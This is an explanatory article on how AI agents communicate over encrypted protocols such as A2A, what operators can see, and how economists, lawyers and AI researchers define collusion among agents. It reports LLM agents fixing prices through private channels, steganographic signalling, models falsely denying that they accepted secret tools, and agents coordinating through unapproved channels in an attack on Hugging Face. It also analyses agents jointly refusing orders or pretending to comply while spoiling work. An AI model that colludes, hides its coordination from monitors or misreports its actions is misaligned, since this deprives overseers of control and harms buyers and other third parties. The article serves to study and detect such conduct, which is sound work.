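# Coordination and collusion among AI agents on private, encrypted networks

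## AI agents on a network and who can read their messages

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, which lets it take actions as well as answer questions. A chatbot can draft an email, while an agent can also look up the recipient, send the email, wait for the reply and book the meeting. The recipient may well be another agent. Agents that can exchange messages can also plan together, and the people responsible for them cannot always read those messages. How much anyone can read depends on their position along the message's route and on what kind of encryption, if any, protects it.

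An AI agent's operator is whoever runs it and can inspect its model's inputs and outputs. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a home computer is both. A traveller who uses a booking agent on a travel company's website is only the principal. The traveller bears the consequences of whatever the agent agrees to, but the company, as operator, can inspect the logs.

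### How a message gets from one model to another

A language model has no network connection of its own. It takes in and produces text (many models also handle images and sound), and an ordinary program controlled by the operator handles the network communication. To send a message, the model writes the addressee and the message in a format the program recognises, and the program turns this into a network request. A second program receives the request and adds the message to the second model's input, alongside that agent's instructions and the history of the job. The reply travels back the same way.

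The message exists as readable text at two points, just after the first model writes it and just before the second model reads it. At both points, it is on a machine that an operator controls.

Two agents built by different companies need a common format to communicate. The best-known attempt at one is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google launched in April 2025 and soon gave to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. The first stable version of A2A appeared in March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, though this is the foundation's own count and supporting A2A does not necessarily mean using it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) names Huawei as one company that has deployed A2A, as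 the standard link between the assistant on its phones and the agents inside apps.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects. Another agent first reads the agent card, a file at a fixed address on the owner's website that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Work is then organized as a task, which has an identifier and a state. A task starts as submitted, moves to working, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected; it can also pause while the agent waits for more information or for permission. Within a task, the two sides exchange messages containing text, files or structured data. The task's output, such as a document, is called an artifact.

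A2A is designed to keep agents opaque to each other. The sender gets the other agent's card, the state of the task, the messages and the result, but has no access to the other agent's tools, memory or plans. This makes commercial sense, since few companies would connect their agents to a competitor's if it meant exposing these. It also means that an operator who reads every message its own agent receives still cannot see why the other agent sent it.

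The A2A specification relies mostly on standard web security. Production systems must encrypt their connections with HTTPS, which browsers use to connect to sites such as banks, or with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol underlying HTTPS. The agent requesting work should check the other server's certificate, and the server must authenticate every request it receives.

### One message, three arrangements

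Suppose a bicycle maker's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent the price of 2,000 brake sets. The message passes through a relay, a machine that accepts messages and forwards them. Relays are common in business systems. *Agent-to-Agent Protocol*, technical documentation from the vendor Solace, describes A2A messages that travel through an event broker, a server that sorts messages by topic and delivers them. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts agentgateway, a project that handles routing, policy and monitoring at the edge of a company's agent systems.

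If the message travels as plain text, everyone along the route can read it, including the relay and the network provider that carries the traffic. Either could also change "2,000" to "200", and the supplier's agent would have no way to notice.

With encryption in transit, the purchasing agent's program opens a TLS connection to the relay, so the network provider now carries the message in encrypted form. The connection ends at the relay, which decrypts the message and can read it, log it, check it against a policy or refuse to pass it on. If the relay forwards the message, it encrypts it again for a second connection to the supplier.

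End-to-end encryption is encryption that only the sender and the receiver can undo. *Pilot Protocol*, a network for agents, works this way. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026), a study of 626 agents on that network, describes how two agents first derive a shared secret through Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In its textbook form, one side picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a*, the other picks *b* and sends *g^b*, and each raises the value it received to the power of its own secret number. Both arrive at *g^(ab)*, which an eavesdropper who saw only the two public values cannot feasibly compute. (Pilot uses an elliptic-curve variant.) The shared secret then serves as the key for a standard cipher, so the network's own relay can observe only the source, destination, port, packet size and timing.

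Such facts are metadata, which is information about a message other than its content, like its sender, recipient, size, and time of sending.

| Arrangement | The relay sees | The network provider sees | Each operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Content and metadata | Content and metadata | Everything its own agent sends and receives, in readable form |
| Encryption in transit, with a relay that decrypts | Content and metadata | Which machines contact the relay, when, and how much data passes | The same |
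| End-to-end encryption | Metadata only | Which machines contact the relay, when, and how much data passes | The same |

The literature uses these terms loosely. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) lists A2A among the protocols that support end-to-end encryption, while the specification's basic requirement is HTTPS or TLS. Both can be right, because the protection depends on who holds the keys in a given system. If two agents connect directly, TLS runs from one to the other and no intermediary has a key. If their traffic passes through a gateway that decrypts it, as it does at many companies, the same protocol provides encryption in transit only.

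*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends TLS for all A2A traffic and a further layer of end-to-end encryption for sensitive payloads, so that proxies and load balancers cannot read them. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) describes SLIM, a newer way of carrying agents' messages with end-to-end encryption built in. None of these measures is meant to hide the communication graph, which shows which agents talk to each other. If the bicycle maker's agent contacts four brake suppliers on Monday and only one of them, forty times, on Tuesday, the operator of a relay that carries those messages can make a reasonable guess about who is winning the contract.

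### Who is left in the dark

The last column of the table is the same in every row because a model normally needs readable input, so someone on the operator's side has to decrypt each message before it reaches the model. Encryption therefore stops intermediaries from reading the messages, but each operator can still read everything its own agent sends and receives. The bicycle maker, for example, can find out what its agent told the supplier, however strong the cipher was.

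To read its agents' messages, an operator has to keep records and look at them. Google's early enterprise guidance for A2A recommends detailed logs on both the sending and the receiving side. A hobbyist who leaves an agent running on an old laptop is also an operator, with the same technical ability to inspect messages, but may not intend to use it. Where an operator rents its model from an AI company, the company's servers also have to process the readable text, so the company could in principle read it too.

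As more operators join a network, each can read a smaller share of the conversations on it. If *n* agents each have a different operator, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs of agents. Each operator can read the traffic of the *n* − 1 pairs that include its own agent, which is 2/*n* of the total. That share is everything on a network of two agents and a fifth on a network of ten. On a network the size of the one in the Pilot study, it would be about 0.3 per cent if every agent had its own operator. Real networks are less uniform, since some people run several agents and most pairs never talk, but the same trend holds.

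When agents delegate to other agents, an operator may not know about conversations further down the chain. Say the supplier's agent asks a freight company's agent about delivery before it quotes a price. The bicycle maker's operator sees the quote but doesn't know about the conversation with the freight company. If the supplier and the freight company agreed to pad the bill, the bicycle maker would see only the bill. Ghumare reports that developers commonly complain about a milder version of the problem, in which one request can cross several systems with separate logs and somebody has to piece the traces together afterwards.

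In the example, a relay that decrypts messages is the only party that might see all of these conversations at once. The main loss to oversight from end-to-end encryption is that the relay can no longer read the messages and sees only which agents contact each other. Each operator can still see everything it could see before. Relays may not have used their access to look for trouble, however, and many exist only to move traffic.

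### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption is a partial exception to the rule that somebody at each end can read everything. It allows a computer to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If E(x) is the encrypted form of x, the computer can combine E(3) and E(5) into E(8) without access to any of the three numbers.

Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCrypt*, put this to work in a framework for agents that handle sensitive data. Most of the team works at J.P. Morgan's AI research group. They start from the view that language models make mistakes and will go on making them, so that privacy cannot rest on a model's good judgement. Their framework has three levels:

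- **Level 1** is plain exchange with no protection, fit for public information such as product details.
- **Level 2** covers looking things up. Every cell in a database carries a policy on who may read it. When an agent fetches a cell, a tool encrypts the contents under that policy before the agent receives them. An agent that fetches the boss's salary by mistake passes on a string that the person who asked cannot open.
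- **Level 3** covers calculation. A fixed program around the model, which the team calls a wrapper, tracks which private data went into a result and encrypts the result so that only someone entitled to *all* of those data can read it.

The strict rule at level 3 blocks questions whose answers would indirectly reveal restricted data. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's if he does not. She is allowed to know either number, but which one she gets would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. Because the answer depends on Charlie's record, the wrapper locks it and Alice learns nothing. The rule would also block harmless statistics, so pre-approved tools, such as one that releases an industry average, can attach their own looser policy.

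In Karthikeyan and colleagues' tests of level 3, the data stayed encrypted while the model chose the database, the rows and columns, and the tool, such as a sum or a percentile. It picked the wrong database in about 5.5 per cent of cases, the wrong part of the data in 1.4 per cent and the wrong tool in 4 per cent. Another 3.5 per cent ended in runtime errors. They report no leak of private data in any of these failures. The encryption does not depend on the model's decisions, so this result owes more to the design than to the number of trials. They acknowledge, however, that someone must tag the sensitive data correctly beforehand, and that the answer to a permitted question still reveals some information about the data.

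The exception is quite narrow for oversight. An operator may host a calculation on figures it cannot read, and may forward a result that only someone else can open. But the model still reads the question and writes its choice of tool in plain language, and the wrapper never passes it ciphertext. *AgentCrypt* therefore hides data but gives two models no way to hold a conversation that their operators cannot read.

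### Closed, encrypted, signed, hidden

People tend to run four properties of a channel together, and arguments about "secret" agent networks often go wrong at this point.

A *closed* channel is one that some party responsible for oversight cannot read or does not know about. It need not be encrypted. A text file in a shared folder is a closed channel if agents leave notes in it and nobody in charge knows the file exists. A channel can also be closed to some parties and open to others. For example, an end-to-end encrypted exchange is closed to the relay but open to both operators.

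An *encrypted* channel protects the content from anyone without the key. If both operators keep logs and give them to an auditor, the channel is still encrypted but is not closed to the auditor.

A *signed* message carries proof of who sent it. The sender uses a private key to compute a tag from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the tag fits. Signing does not hide the text. Some of the OpenAI agents that built their own message boards in 2026 signed their posts, which suggests they were trying to prevent impersonation more than to keep the posts private.

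Encryption with a shared key partly establishes who sent a message. If only two agents hold the key, each knows that a valid message came from the other, but neither can prove it to an outsider because either of them could have written it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends signing messages as well as encrypting them, so that the receiver can later show that a specific message came from a specific sender. This is useful to anyone investigating a dispute between two companies' agents.

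A signature shows that a message was produced with a certain key, but not who holds that key. A2A makes signatures on agent cards optional, and the Linux Foundation promotes signed cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare makes the narrower claim that a valid signature shows nobody has altered the card since its owner signed it. He treats whether to trust the organisation behind the key as a separate decision. He still urges developers to check signatures, because an attacker can forge a copy of a trusted card and change only the address, so that the work goes to a stranger.

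A *hidden* message is disguised as ordinary text, so a person who can read every word may still not notice the message.

### Why honest operators encrypt

Encryption between agents is normal and mostly a good thing. Like a bank website's use of HTTPS, it is not evidence of bad intent.

Protection against tampering is perhaps the most pressing reason to encrypt agents' messages, and it matters more for agents than for older software. A conventional program that receives a price accepts a number and rejects everything else. An agent passes the text it receives to a model, which may follow an instruction inserted by an attacker. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) lists malicious prompt injection among the main threats to agents' traffic, along with interception, impersonation and data theft. Encryption in transit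 stops a stranger on the network from altering a message, but it doesn't protect against a malicious agent at the other end or a relay that decrypts messages.

Agents also handle personal data that privacy law protects, for example when they arrange a medical appointment or a loan. In its guidance for A2A, Google tells developers to comply with rules such as the European Union's GDPR and the American health-privacy law HIPAA. Karthikeyan and colleagues modelled their test cases on the same kind of law, including the American rules on student records and bank customers' data.

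The everyday reason to encrypt agents' messages is to protect trade secrets. A bicycle maker does not want the company relaying its messages to know what it pays for brakes, and the brake supplier does not want its other customers to find out. When competitors' agents use the same relay, end-to-end encryption means that none of them has to trust the relay's owner with the contents of their messages.

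Passwords and access tokens need protection even from the agents that pass them along. An agent may need permission to use another system during a job, and if the credential is sent inside the messages, every agent in the chain can read it. The A2A specification therefore recommends sending credentials by a separate secure route. If they must pass through the chain, it recommends encrypting them so that only the agent that requested them can read them, and the operators of the agents in between cannot.

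## What counts as collusion between machines

In most uses of the word, collusion between AI agents is coordination that serves the group and that the agents' principals, or the rules that apply to the agents, do not allow. Agents coordinate when they choose their actions based on what the others do or what they expect the others to do. A private channel alone is not a sign of collusion, because honest operators encrypt their agents' traffic too.

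Two agents book jobs for bicycle mechanics in the same town. They exchange two messages and agree that one will take every job north of the river and the other every job to the south. This is scheduling if both agents work for one repair firm. If they work for competing firms, the same messages create a cartel, and a customer in the north can no longer get two quotes.

### Which parts of the definition are necessary

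Collusion takes at least two agents. Copies of one model, each running with its own memory, count as separate agents. A single agent that leaves notes for itself is a less clear case. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen et al., 2026) excludes groups of one from its definition but adds that "self-collusion" may be worth modelling where agents use a message board.

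The agents' actions must also depend on one another. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) proves that, in a simple repeated game between learning programs, agents whose actions are entirely uncorrelated never find collusion worthwhile. Correlation is not enough, though, because agents can be responding to the same outside event, as when two shops both raise the price of umbrellas because it is raining. Rose and colleagues would ideally test for causation by deleting a message, running the situation again and checking whether the agent still takes the harmful action. Since investigators can rarely rerun events, Rose and colleagues settle for a working definition that requires only messages followed by harmful actions.

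The requirement that the group gain is harder to defend. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave pairs of small language models a private channel in two four-player games. In a bluffing game called Liar's Bar, the insiders' average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points, while the outsiders' fell from 3.9 to 3.1. In Cleanup, where players collect apples and can briefly freeze one another, the insiders' average fell from 6.8 to 5.9, which was not a statistically significant change, and the outsiders' fell from 5.5 to 0.3. Zeng and Rudzicz still count the second case as collusion, because the pair's running total rose above its level in games without the channel. But the clearest effect in Cleanup was the damage to the other players. Since a cartel that loses money is still a cartel, it seems better to read "serves the group" loosely, as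 advancing some goal the agents are working towards, whether or not they reach it.

Without a prohibition, the other parts of the definition describe teamwork. People disagree about whose prohibition counts. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) use the rules the system's designer intended. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) refers more broadly to prescribed rules or norms. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the agreement that binds all the organisations in a shared environment.

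Coordination between agents must count as collusion if either their principals would object to it or it breaks public rules. A test based only on the principals' objections would miss most price-fixing because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a company whose agents fix prices typically benefits while consumers pay. A test based only on public rules might miss two agents that together deceived their owner about unfinished work.

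### How economists, lawyers and computer scientists define it

By "collusion", economists usually mean that sellers use reward and punishment to hold prices above the competitive level. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines the competitive level as the Nash equilibrium of a single round, where no seller can do better by changing only its own price. A collusive plan has one path that the sellers normally follow and, for each seller, a punishment path that they switch to if that seller deviates.

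Suppose two brake suppliers would charge 20 euros a set under competition, but both charge 26. If one cuts its price to 24 to win an order, the other drops to 20 for a few weeks, and then both return to 26. They can do this without communicating. The definition also requires that the plan harm somebody outside the group, in this case the buyers. If *w*(*t*) is the buyers' welfare in round *t* and *δ* is a discount factor below 1, their total welfare is *w*(1) + *δw*(2) + *δ*²*w*(3) and so on, and the plan is collusive only if this total is lower than it would be under competition.

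Some economic measures of collusion depend only on the result, not the punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses an index that runs from 0 per cent at the competitive equilibrium to 100 per cent at the outcome a monopolist would choose. On such a scale, a price of 26 euros gets the same score whether a threat, a coincidence or a mistake keeps it there.

Competition lawyers start with how sellers arrived at a price, because the core offence in both the European Union and the United States is an agreement between independent firms. An agreement to fix prices is generally unlawful even if it never raises a price. In *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Brambilla (2025) describes the gap this leaves in Article 101(1)(a) of the EU's founding treaty. Companies may deploy self-learning pricing programs that come to coordinate without human input or explicit agreement, and the companies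 may not know it. The economist Joseph Harrington describes a similar gap in American law in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He argues that programs which choose their own pricing rules and end up colluding do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, and he proposes a path towards making such collusion unlawful.

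Research on AI agents often uses the payoff-based definition in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023). A group's behaviour is "weakly collusive" if, compared with how the group normally behaves, it raises the expected total reward of at least two insiders and lowers that of at least one victim, with later rewards counting for less. It is "strongly collusive" if the normal behaviour and the suspected behaviour are also both Nash equilibria. Zeng and Rudzicz test only for the weak form because language models do not necessarily play equilibrium strategies.

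Rose and colleagues object that nobody knows whether a language model has consistent preferences for *U* to measure. They also object to fixed labels, since an agent can be a victim in one round and an insider in the next. Their third objection is that the definition doesn't require the agents to communicate. Their own definition requires communication and a harmful action, and an outside party such as the operator decides which actions are harmful. However, they count observing another agent's past actions as communication. By that standard, every seller in a marketplace with public prices communicates with every other, so the communication requirement rules out very little there.

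Security researchers tend to define collusion as a departure from what the designer intended. For Motwani and colleagues, agents collude when they coordinate in ways that deviate from the designer's intended rules. *Colosseum* (2026) applies the same idea to agents with a shared task. A coalition colludes if it steers the system away from the stated objective, and the auditor measures the loss against that objective. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines collusion most broadly, as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of its interaction with other agents, whether or not anyone gains.

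These definitions give different answers for the brake suppliers. If the two agents agree in writing on 26 euros and both break the agreement the same afternoon, a lawyer has a case, but an economist has no price rise to measure. If they instead settle on 26 euros by trial and error, without exchanging a message, the economist sees a clear case of collusion, though the lawyer may have no offence to charge.

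### Whether collusion has to be secret

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines colluding agents as ones that "secretly coordinate" against the designer's rules. Foxabbott and colleagues leave secrecy out of their definition, reasoning that the harm is the same either way. This seems right. Two suppliers that published their price-fixing plan on a website would still overcharge every buyer who had no other supplier.

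AI agents tend to hide collusion once it is punished, and Motwani and colleagues show why with a small model. They split an agent's objective into a main goal, such as profit, and conditions on how it may reach that goal, such as a penalty for fraud. Suppose honest behaviour scores 10, collusion scores 15, and getting caught subtracts 8. Open collusion yields 7, worse than honesty. Undetected collusion yields the full 15, so an agent that simply pursues the highest score will prefer it to both. This ranking depends on hiding taking little effort and working reliably. With these numbers, honesty becomes the better choice again if an overseer catches more than five in eight secret attempts.

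Motwani and colleagues established the term "secret collusion", which refers only to agents that communicate by steganography, or disguising messages as innocuous ones. Their model lets agents encrypt messages as long as the monitor can decrypt them. Agents that fix prices in plain language over a link the monitor cannot decrypt are colluding, but this is not secret collusion in this sense because they do not disguise the fact that they are communicating.

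### Explicit, tacit and covert collusion

Reid and colleagues divide collusion by how agents arrive at a common strategy. In explicit collusion, the agents discuss the strategy openly with one another. Monitoring their messages catches this kind most easily.

In tacit collusion, the agents only watch one another's actions. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an online marketplace whose terms forbid price collusion. Several large sellers each deploy a sales agent instructed to maximise profit. Over many adjustments, each agent learns that competitors match its price cuts, which shrinks everyone's margins, and that they often follow its price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level. The sellers exchange no messages, so an investigator could not detect the collusion by reading their communications. For evidence outside simulation, Reid and colleagues cite a study of German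 petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36 per cent after the stations adopted pricing software. That software was not based on language models, and the programs had no channel for communicating with one another.

Covert collusion, which Reid and colleagues call steganographic, uses signals meant to escape notice. An agent can signal through its choice of words, the topics it emphasises, or its actions, such as the size or timing of a bid. The evidence they cite for language models is fairly weak. In one experiment, GPT-4o agents playing repeated games developed simple signalling strategies of the kind that covert collusion would need, but these did not amount to a working conspiracy.

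The scheme conflates how the agents reach an understanding with whether an overseer can see them do it. Price-fixing in plain English over a link that no overseer can read is both explicit and covert. Collusion on closed channels will often be both, since the agents have little reason to disguise a message that nobody else can open.

### Five hard cases

The table applies four of the definitions to cases where intuitions pull in different directions.

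| Case | Economist: prices held up by punishment | Lawyer: agreement between firms | Payoffs: insiders gain, victims lose | Designer's intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner's two agents divide work over an encrypted link | No | No | Yes, if a competitor's agent loses business | Only if the owner forbade it |
| Two rival firms' agents do the same | Only if a threat keeps them to it | Yes, if a court can attribute the deal to the firms | Yes, if another agent in the market loses | No, if both firms wanted it |
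| Agents share answers in a test meant to be taken alone | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agents refuse a harmful order together | No | No | No | Depends on whose rules count |
| Copies of one model choose alike without contact | Only if each would punish a price cut | No | Yes, if others lose | No |

A definition of collusion based only on payoffs is too broad. If a repair firm's two agents divide the town between them and this lets the firm finish more jobs, both agents gain and a competitor's agent loses, which meets every condition for weak collusion. Most successful businesses would also meet those conditions. Reid and colleagues avoid this problem by reserving "algorithmic collusion" for agents with different principals. Agents with the same owner can still work against that owner, for instance by agreeing on a padded cost estimate when the owner asked for independent ones. Reid and colleagues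 classify agents that cover for each other separately, as coordinated deception.

Defining collusion by the designer's rules works less well when the agents belong to rival firms. Both firms may welcome an agreement between their agents to divide up work, so only an outside rule, such as competition law or the marketplace's terms, makes it collusion. Encryption affects only how hard the agreement is to discover. Some divisions of work between rivals are harmless. For example, two repair firms that share a delivery van may save their customers money.

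Agents that pool their answers in a test harm the examiner, who may then believe that each of them can solve the problems alone, but they don't harm any other agent. The payoff definition requires the victim to be one of the players, so it doesn't count the examiner's loss. Rose and colleagues make the same point about the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through channels nobody had approved. The attack harmed a company outside the exercise but left no agent worse off.

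Joint refusal is the most awkward case for a definition of collusion. Suppose an operator orders five agents to write fake invoices, one of them posts in a shared log that it refuses, and the other four then refuse too. This is collusion under the definition in *Colosseum*, because a coalition has steered the system away from its stated objective. Most people would not call it collusion, because the agents gain nothing and fraud is illegal no matter who orders it.

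However, the stricter reading reflects a real worry. An honest operator cannot let its agents decide together which orders to obey, because agents that do this might also refuse an order to shut down. When agents refuse an order, it helps to know whether each would have refused alone and whether it refused openly. Five agents that each decline on their own and tell the operator so have not coordinated. If they instead agree to pretend to comply while spoiling the work, they have taken the decision away from the operator, even if the order was a bad one.

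Copies of one model may set the same high price because they had the same training. Reid and colleagues list shared models and correlated decisions as risk factors separate from collusion. Under the causal test that Rose and colleagues describe, these copies would not count as colluding, since there is no message to delete. The case is harder if a copy works out that the other sellers run the same model, expects them to reason as it does, and keeps its price high for that reason. It is then coordinating with agents it has never contacted. Prices alone would not distinguish the two cases. A tester could look for the difference by telling the copy that the other sellers run a different model and seeing whether it changes its price.

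### The dispute over intent

Many lawyers hold that collusion requires an understanding between the parties. The best argument for this requirement is that it gives firms a rule they can follow. In a market with few sellers, each seller's decisions depend on what the others do. A petrol station owner who raises her price after the station across the road raises its own is responding to a competitor as any sensible owner would. If that were an offence, she could obey the law only by ignoring the prices around her.

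The strongest reply is that this line made sense when people had to talk in order to collude reliably, but pricing software may be able to collude without communicating. If liability depends on an understanding, and programs can reach the same prices without one, a firm can earn cartel profits by buying the right software and not asking how it sets prices. Courts have begun to rule on the further issue of rivals that buy from the same vendor.

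Much of the research on AI agents does not require intent for collusion and treats harmful effects and dependence between the agents as enough. Foxabbott and colleagues leave intent out because they do not want to assume that artificial systems have any. Motwani and colleagues note that secret collusion can arise simply from training towards a badly specified objective. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without making any claim about what the system understands. Rose and colleagues argue that Foxabbott and colleagues' definition still assumes intent through its use of rewards, because defining collusion by what each agent gains presupposes that the agent wants something.

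The best objection to defining collusion by effects and dependence is that ordinary competition also fits the definition. A petrol station owner's prices depend on her neighbour's, and her customers pay more. A rule against collusion would still have to specify which kinds of dependence it forbids.

The economist's definition suggests a test for collusion by software. A plan to punish price cuts serves much the same purpose as an understanding between people, and an inspector can look for one directly. She can feed a pricing program a simulated price cut by a competitor and record whether it retaliates and later returns to the high price. She can also repeat the same simulated week a thousand times, which she could not do with a human manager. The test would not catch all collusion, and it could flag a program that matches a price cut for innocent reasons, but the inspector would not need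 a theory of what the program intends.

How much of an understanding agents must share to count as colluding also depends on what the finding is for. An operator who wants to stop them from doing damage can act on the effects of their behavior and on whether their actions depend on one another. A court that fines a company has more reason to ask what its managers knew.

Attempts to observe directly whether agents are willing to collude have given unstable results. Zeng and Rudzicz came close to testing for an agreement between machines. An agent could accept or refuse a secret tool, such as the private channel, and then name a partner, but the tool became active only if the partner also consented. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time, even though the offer described the tool as unfair to the other players. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always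 refused that offer, but when the description was neutral they accepted the same private channel in 58 and 100 per cent of trials respectively. Their refusals seem to have depended more on the wording of the offer than on what the tool did.

A false denial afterwards does not prove that an agent meant to collude. In a follow-up with four newer models, Zeng and Rudzicz asked agents that had accepted a neutrally described tool whether they had done so. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 sometimes denied accepting a secret tool when the questioner could see only their public report, but they never denied accepting a fair tool open to every player. Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the secret tools under those conditions, but in most of those trials it also denied accepting the fair ones, which it had no obvious reason to hide. Zeng and Rudzicz write that the test measures how agents report their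 behaviour and does not establish hidden intent.

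## How agents coordinate and what a private channel adds

Colluding agents have to find willing partners, settle on one plan, notice when a member breaks it, and respond in a way that deters breaches. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) takes a similar list from Wikipedia's description of cartels and adds the task of keeping sellers outside the cartel from expanding supply. Messages help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

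On a network of several hundred agents with pseudonyms, an agent that wants a partner has to find one by asking other agents, and asking the wrong one could expose it. Two brake suppliers in a small market don't have this problem because they already know who their rival is. People without a private channel have found clumsy substitutes. For example, bidders in American spectrum auctions signalled to one another through the digits of their bids. In 1997 the regulator devised a system that made bidders choose from a list of permitted bids.

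Messages probably help most with settling on a plan, because many plans would usually work. The brake suppliers could hold their price at 22, 24 or 26 euros, take turns winning orders, or leave each other's customers alone. Under the folk theorem in game theory, a repeated game among sufficiently patient players has an equilibrium for every feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes the players will reach. Sellers who cannot talk may follow a leader, as petrol stations in Perth, Australia, came to time their price jumps by BP's. A line or two is enough to settle on a plan when sellers can talk. The post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reproduces a message in which a DeepSeek R1 seller with a cost of 65 proposes a minimum price of 66 and asks the others not to undercut it.

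Messages do little to expose cheating when prices are public, because everyone can see a price cut. They matter more when a seller can offer a secret discount. A seller who does this has reason to lie about it, so the useful message comes from someone else, such as another supplier who heard about the discount from a customer.

Suppliers can retaliate without sending a message. But a message can prevent a pointless price war, for example if one supplier explains that it cut its price only to clear damaged stock. Messages can also weaken the threat of retaliation. Once a price war has started, both suppliers would earn more by ending it, so cheating becomes less risky if they can easily negotiate a truce.

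### When collusion pays

Economists test whether collusion is stable by comparing what a seller earns from keeping to the plan with what it earns from defecting. Let *C* be a seller's profit per round while everyone colludes, *D* its profit in a round when it defects, and *N* its profit per round after collusion breaks down, with *D* > *C* > *N*. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the seller places on the next round, so a profit of 10 next round is worth 10*δ* today.

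A seller that keeps to the plan forever earns

*C* + *δC* + *δ*²*C* + … = *C*/(1 − *δ*).

Suppose instead that it defects, the others notice after *k* rounds, and they never collude with it again. It earns *D* for *k* rounds and *N* from then on, which comes to

*D*(1 − *δ^k*)/(1 − *δ*) + *δ^k N*/(1 − *δ*).

Collusion holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) gives *C* ≥ *D* − *δ^k*(*D* − *N*), and rearranging gives

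*δ^k* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

With *C* = 10, *D* = 15 and *N* = 5, the right-hand side is 5/10, or 0.5. If the others notice a defection after one round, *δ* must be at least 0.5. If they need three rounds, *δ* must be at least the cube root of 0.5, about 0.79. A seller with a *δ* of 0.7 would cheat if detection took three rounds but not if it took one. A channel that speeds up detection therefore makes collusion easier, even if the agents never use it to discuss prices.

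Permanent punishment is an extreme assumption. With the same profits and *k* = 1, a defector gains 5 once and then loses 5 in every round of punishment. One round is never enough to deter defection, because the loss comes later and so counts for less than the gain. Two rounds are enough if *δ* is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54.

More sellers make collusion harder. The condition becomes *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n* if *n* sellers share a monopoly's profit equally and a defector can take all of it for one round but earns nothing once competition follows. The minimum *δ* is therefore 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five. Simulations with language models seem to follow the same pattern. In the survey *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi reports that coordination is very stable with two agents, breaks down occasionally with three or four, and is hard to sustain with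 five or more.

### Whether *δ* means anything for a language model

For older pricing programs, *δ* is a number that the programmer types in. A common kind, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimated value *Q*(*s*, *p*) for charging price *p* in situation *s*, where the situation is usually the last round's prices. After each round it updates the entry it used:

*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − *α*)*Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α*[profit + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)].

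Here *s*′ is the new situation, the maximum is the best value in the table for that situation, and *α* controls how fast the program learns. If *δ* were zero, the program would ignore future profits, so the threat of a later price war would not affect its choices.

A language model has no such entry, but Ghaemi argues that agents built on language models are patient enough to sustain collusion because their design leads them to maximise discounted future rewards. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. A developer may use a discount factor during training, but it applies to steps in the training tasks and may not carry over to weeks in a market. An agent's apparent patience may come from its instructions instead. An agent told to maximise profit over a year will probably price differently from one told to win today's order.

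*δ* also depends partly on the market, though. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, next round's profit is worth at most 90 per cent of the same profit now, whatever software the seller runs. Also, if firms keep the agents that earn most over a quarter and replace the rest, the remaining agents will tend to act as if they valued the future.

A tester could estimate an agent's effective *δ* by changing *k* or the size of *D* and recording when the agent starts to cheat. If the estimate stayed about the same when the tester reworded the instructions, *δ* would be a useful description of that agent. If the estimate varied widely, the inequality would still show which choice the incentives favor, but it would not predict what the agent does.

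### Prices without messages

Research on this question is older than language-model agents. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea of algorithmic collusion to about 2015 and credits a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and co-authors with making it a heated topic. In that paper, Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices against one another in a simulated market and learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. *Institutional AI* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that the stability of such prices depends on timing and on what each program can observe, as the factor *k* in the inequality would suggest.

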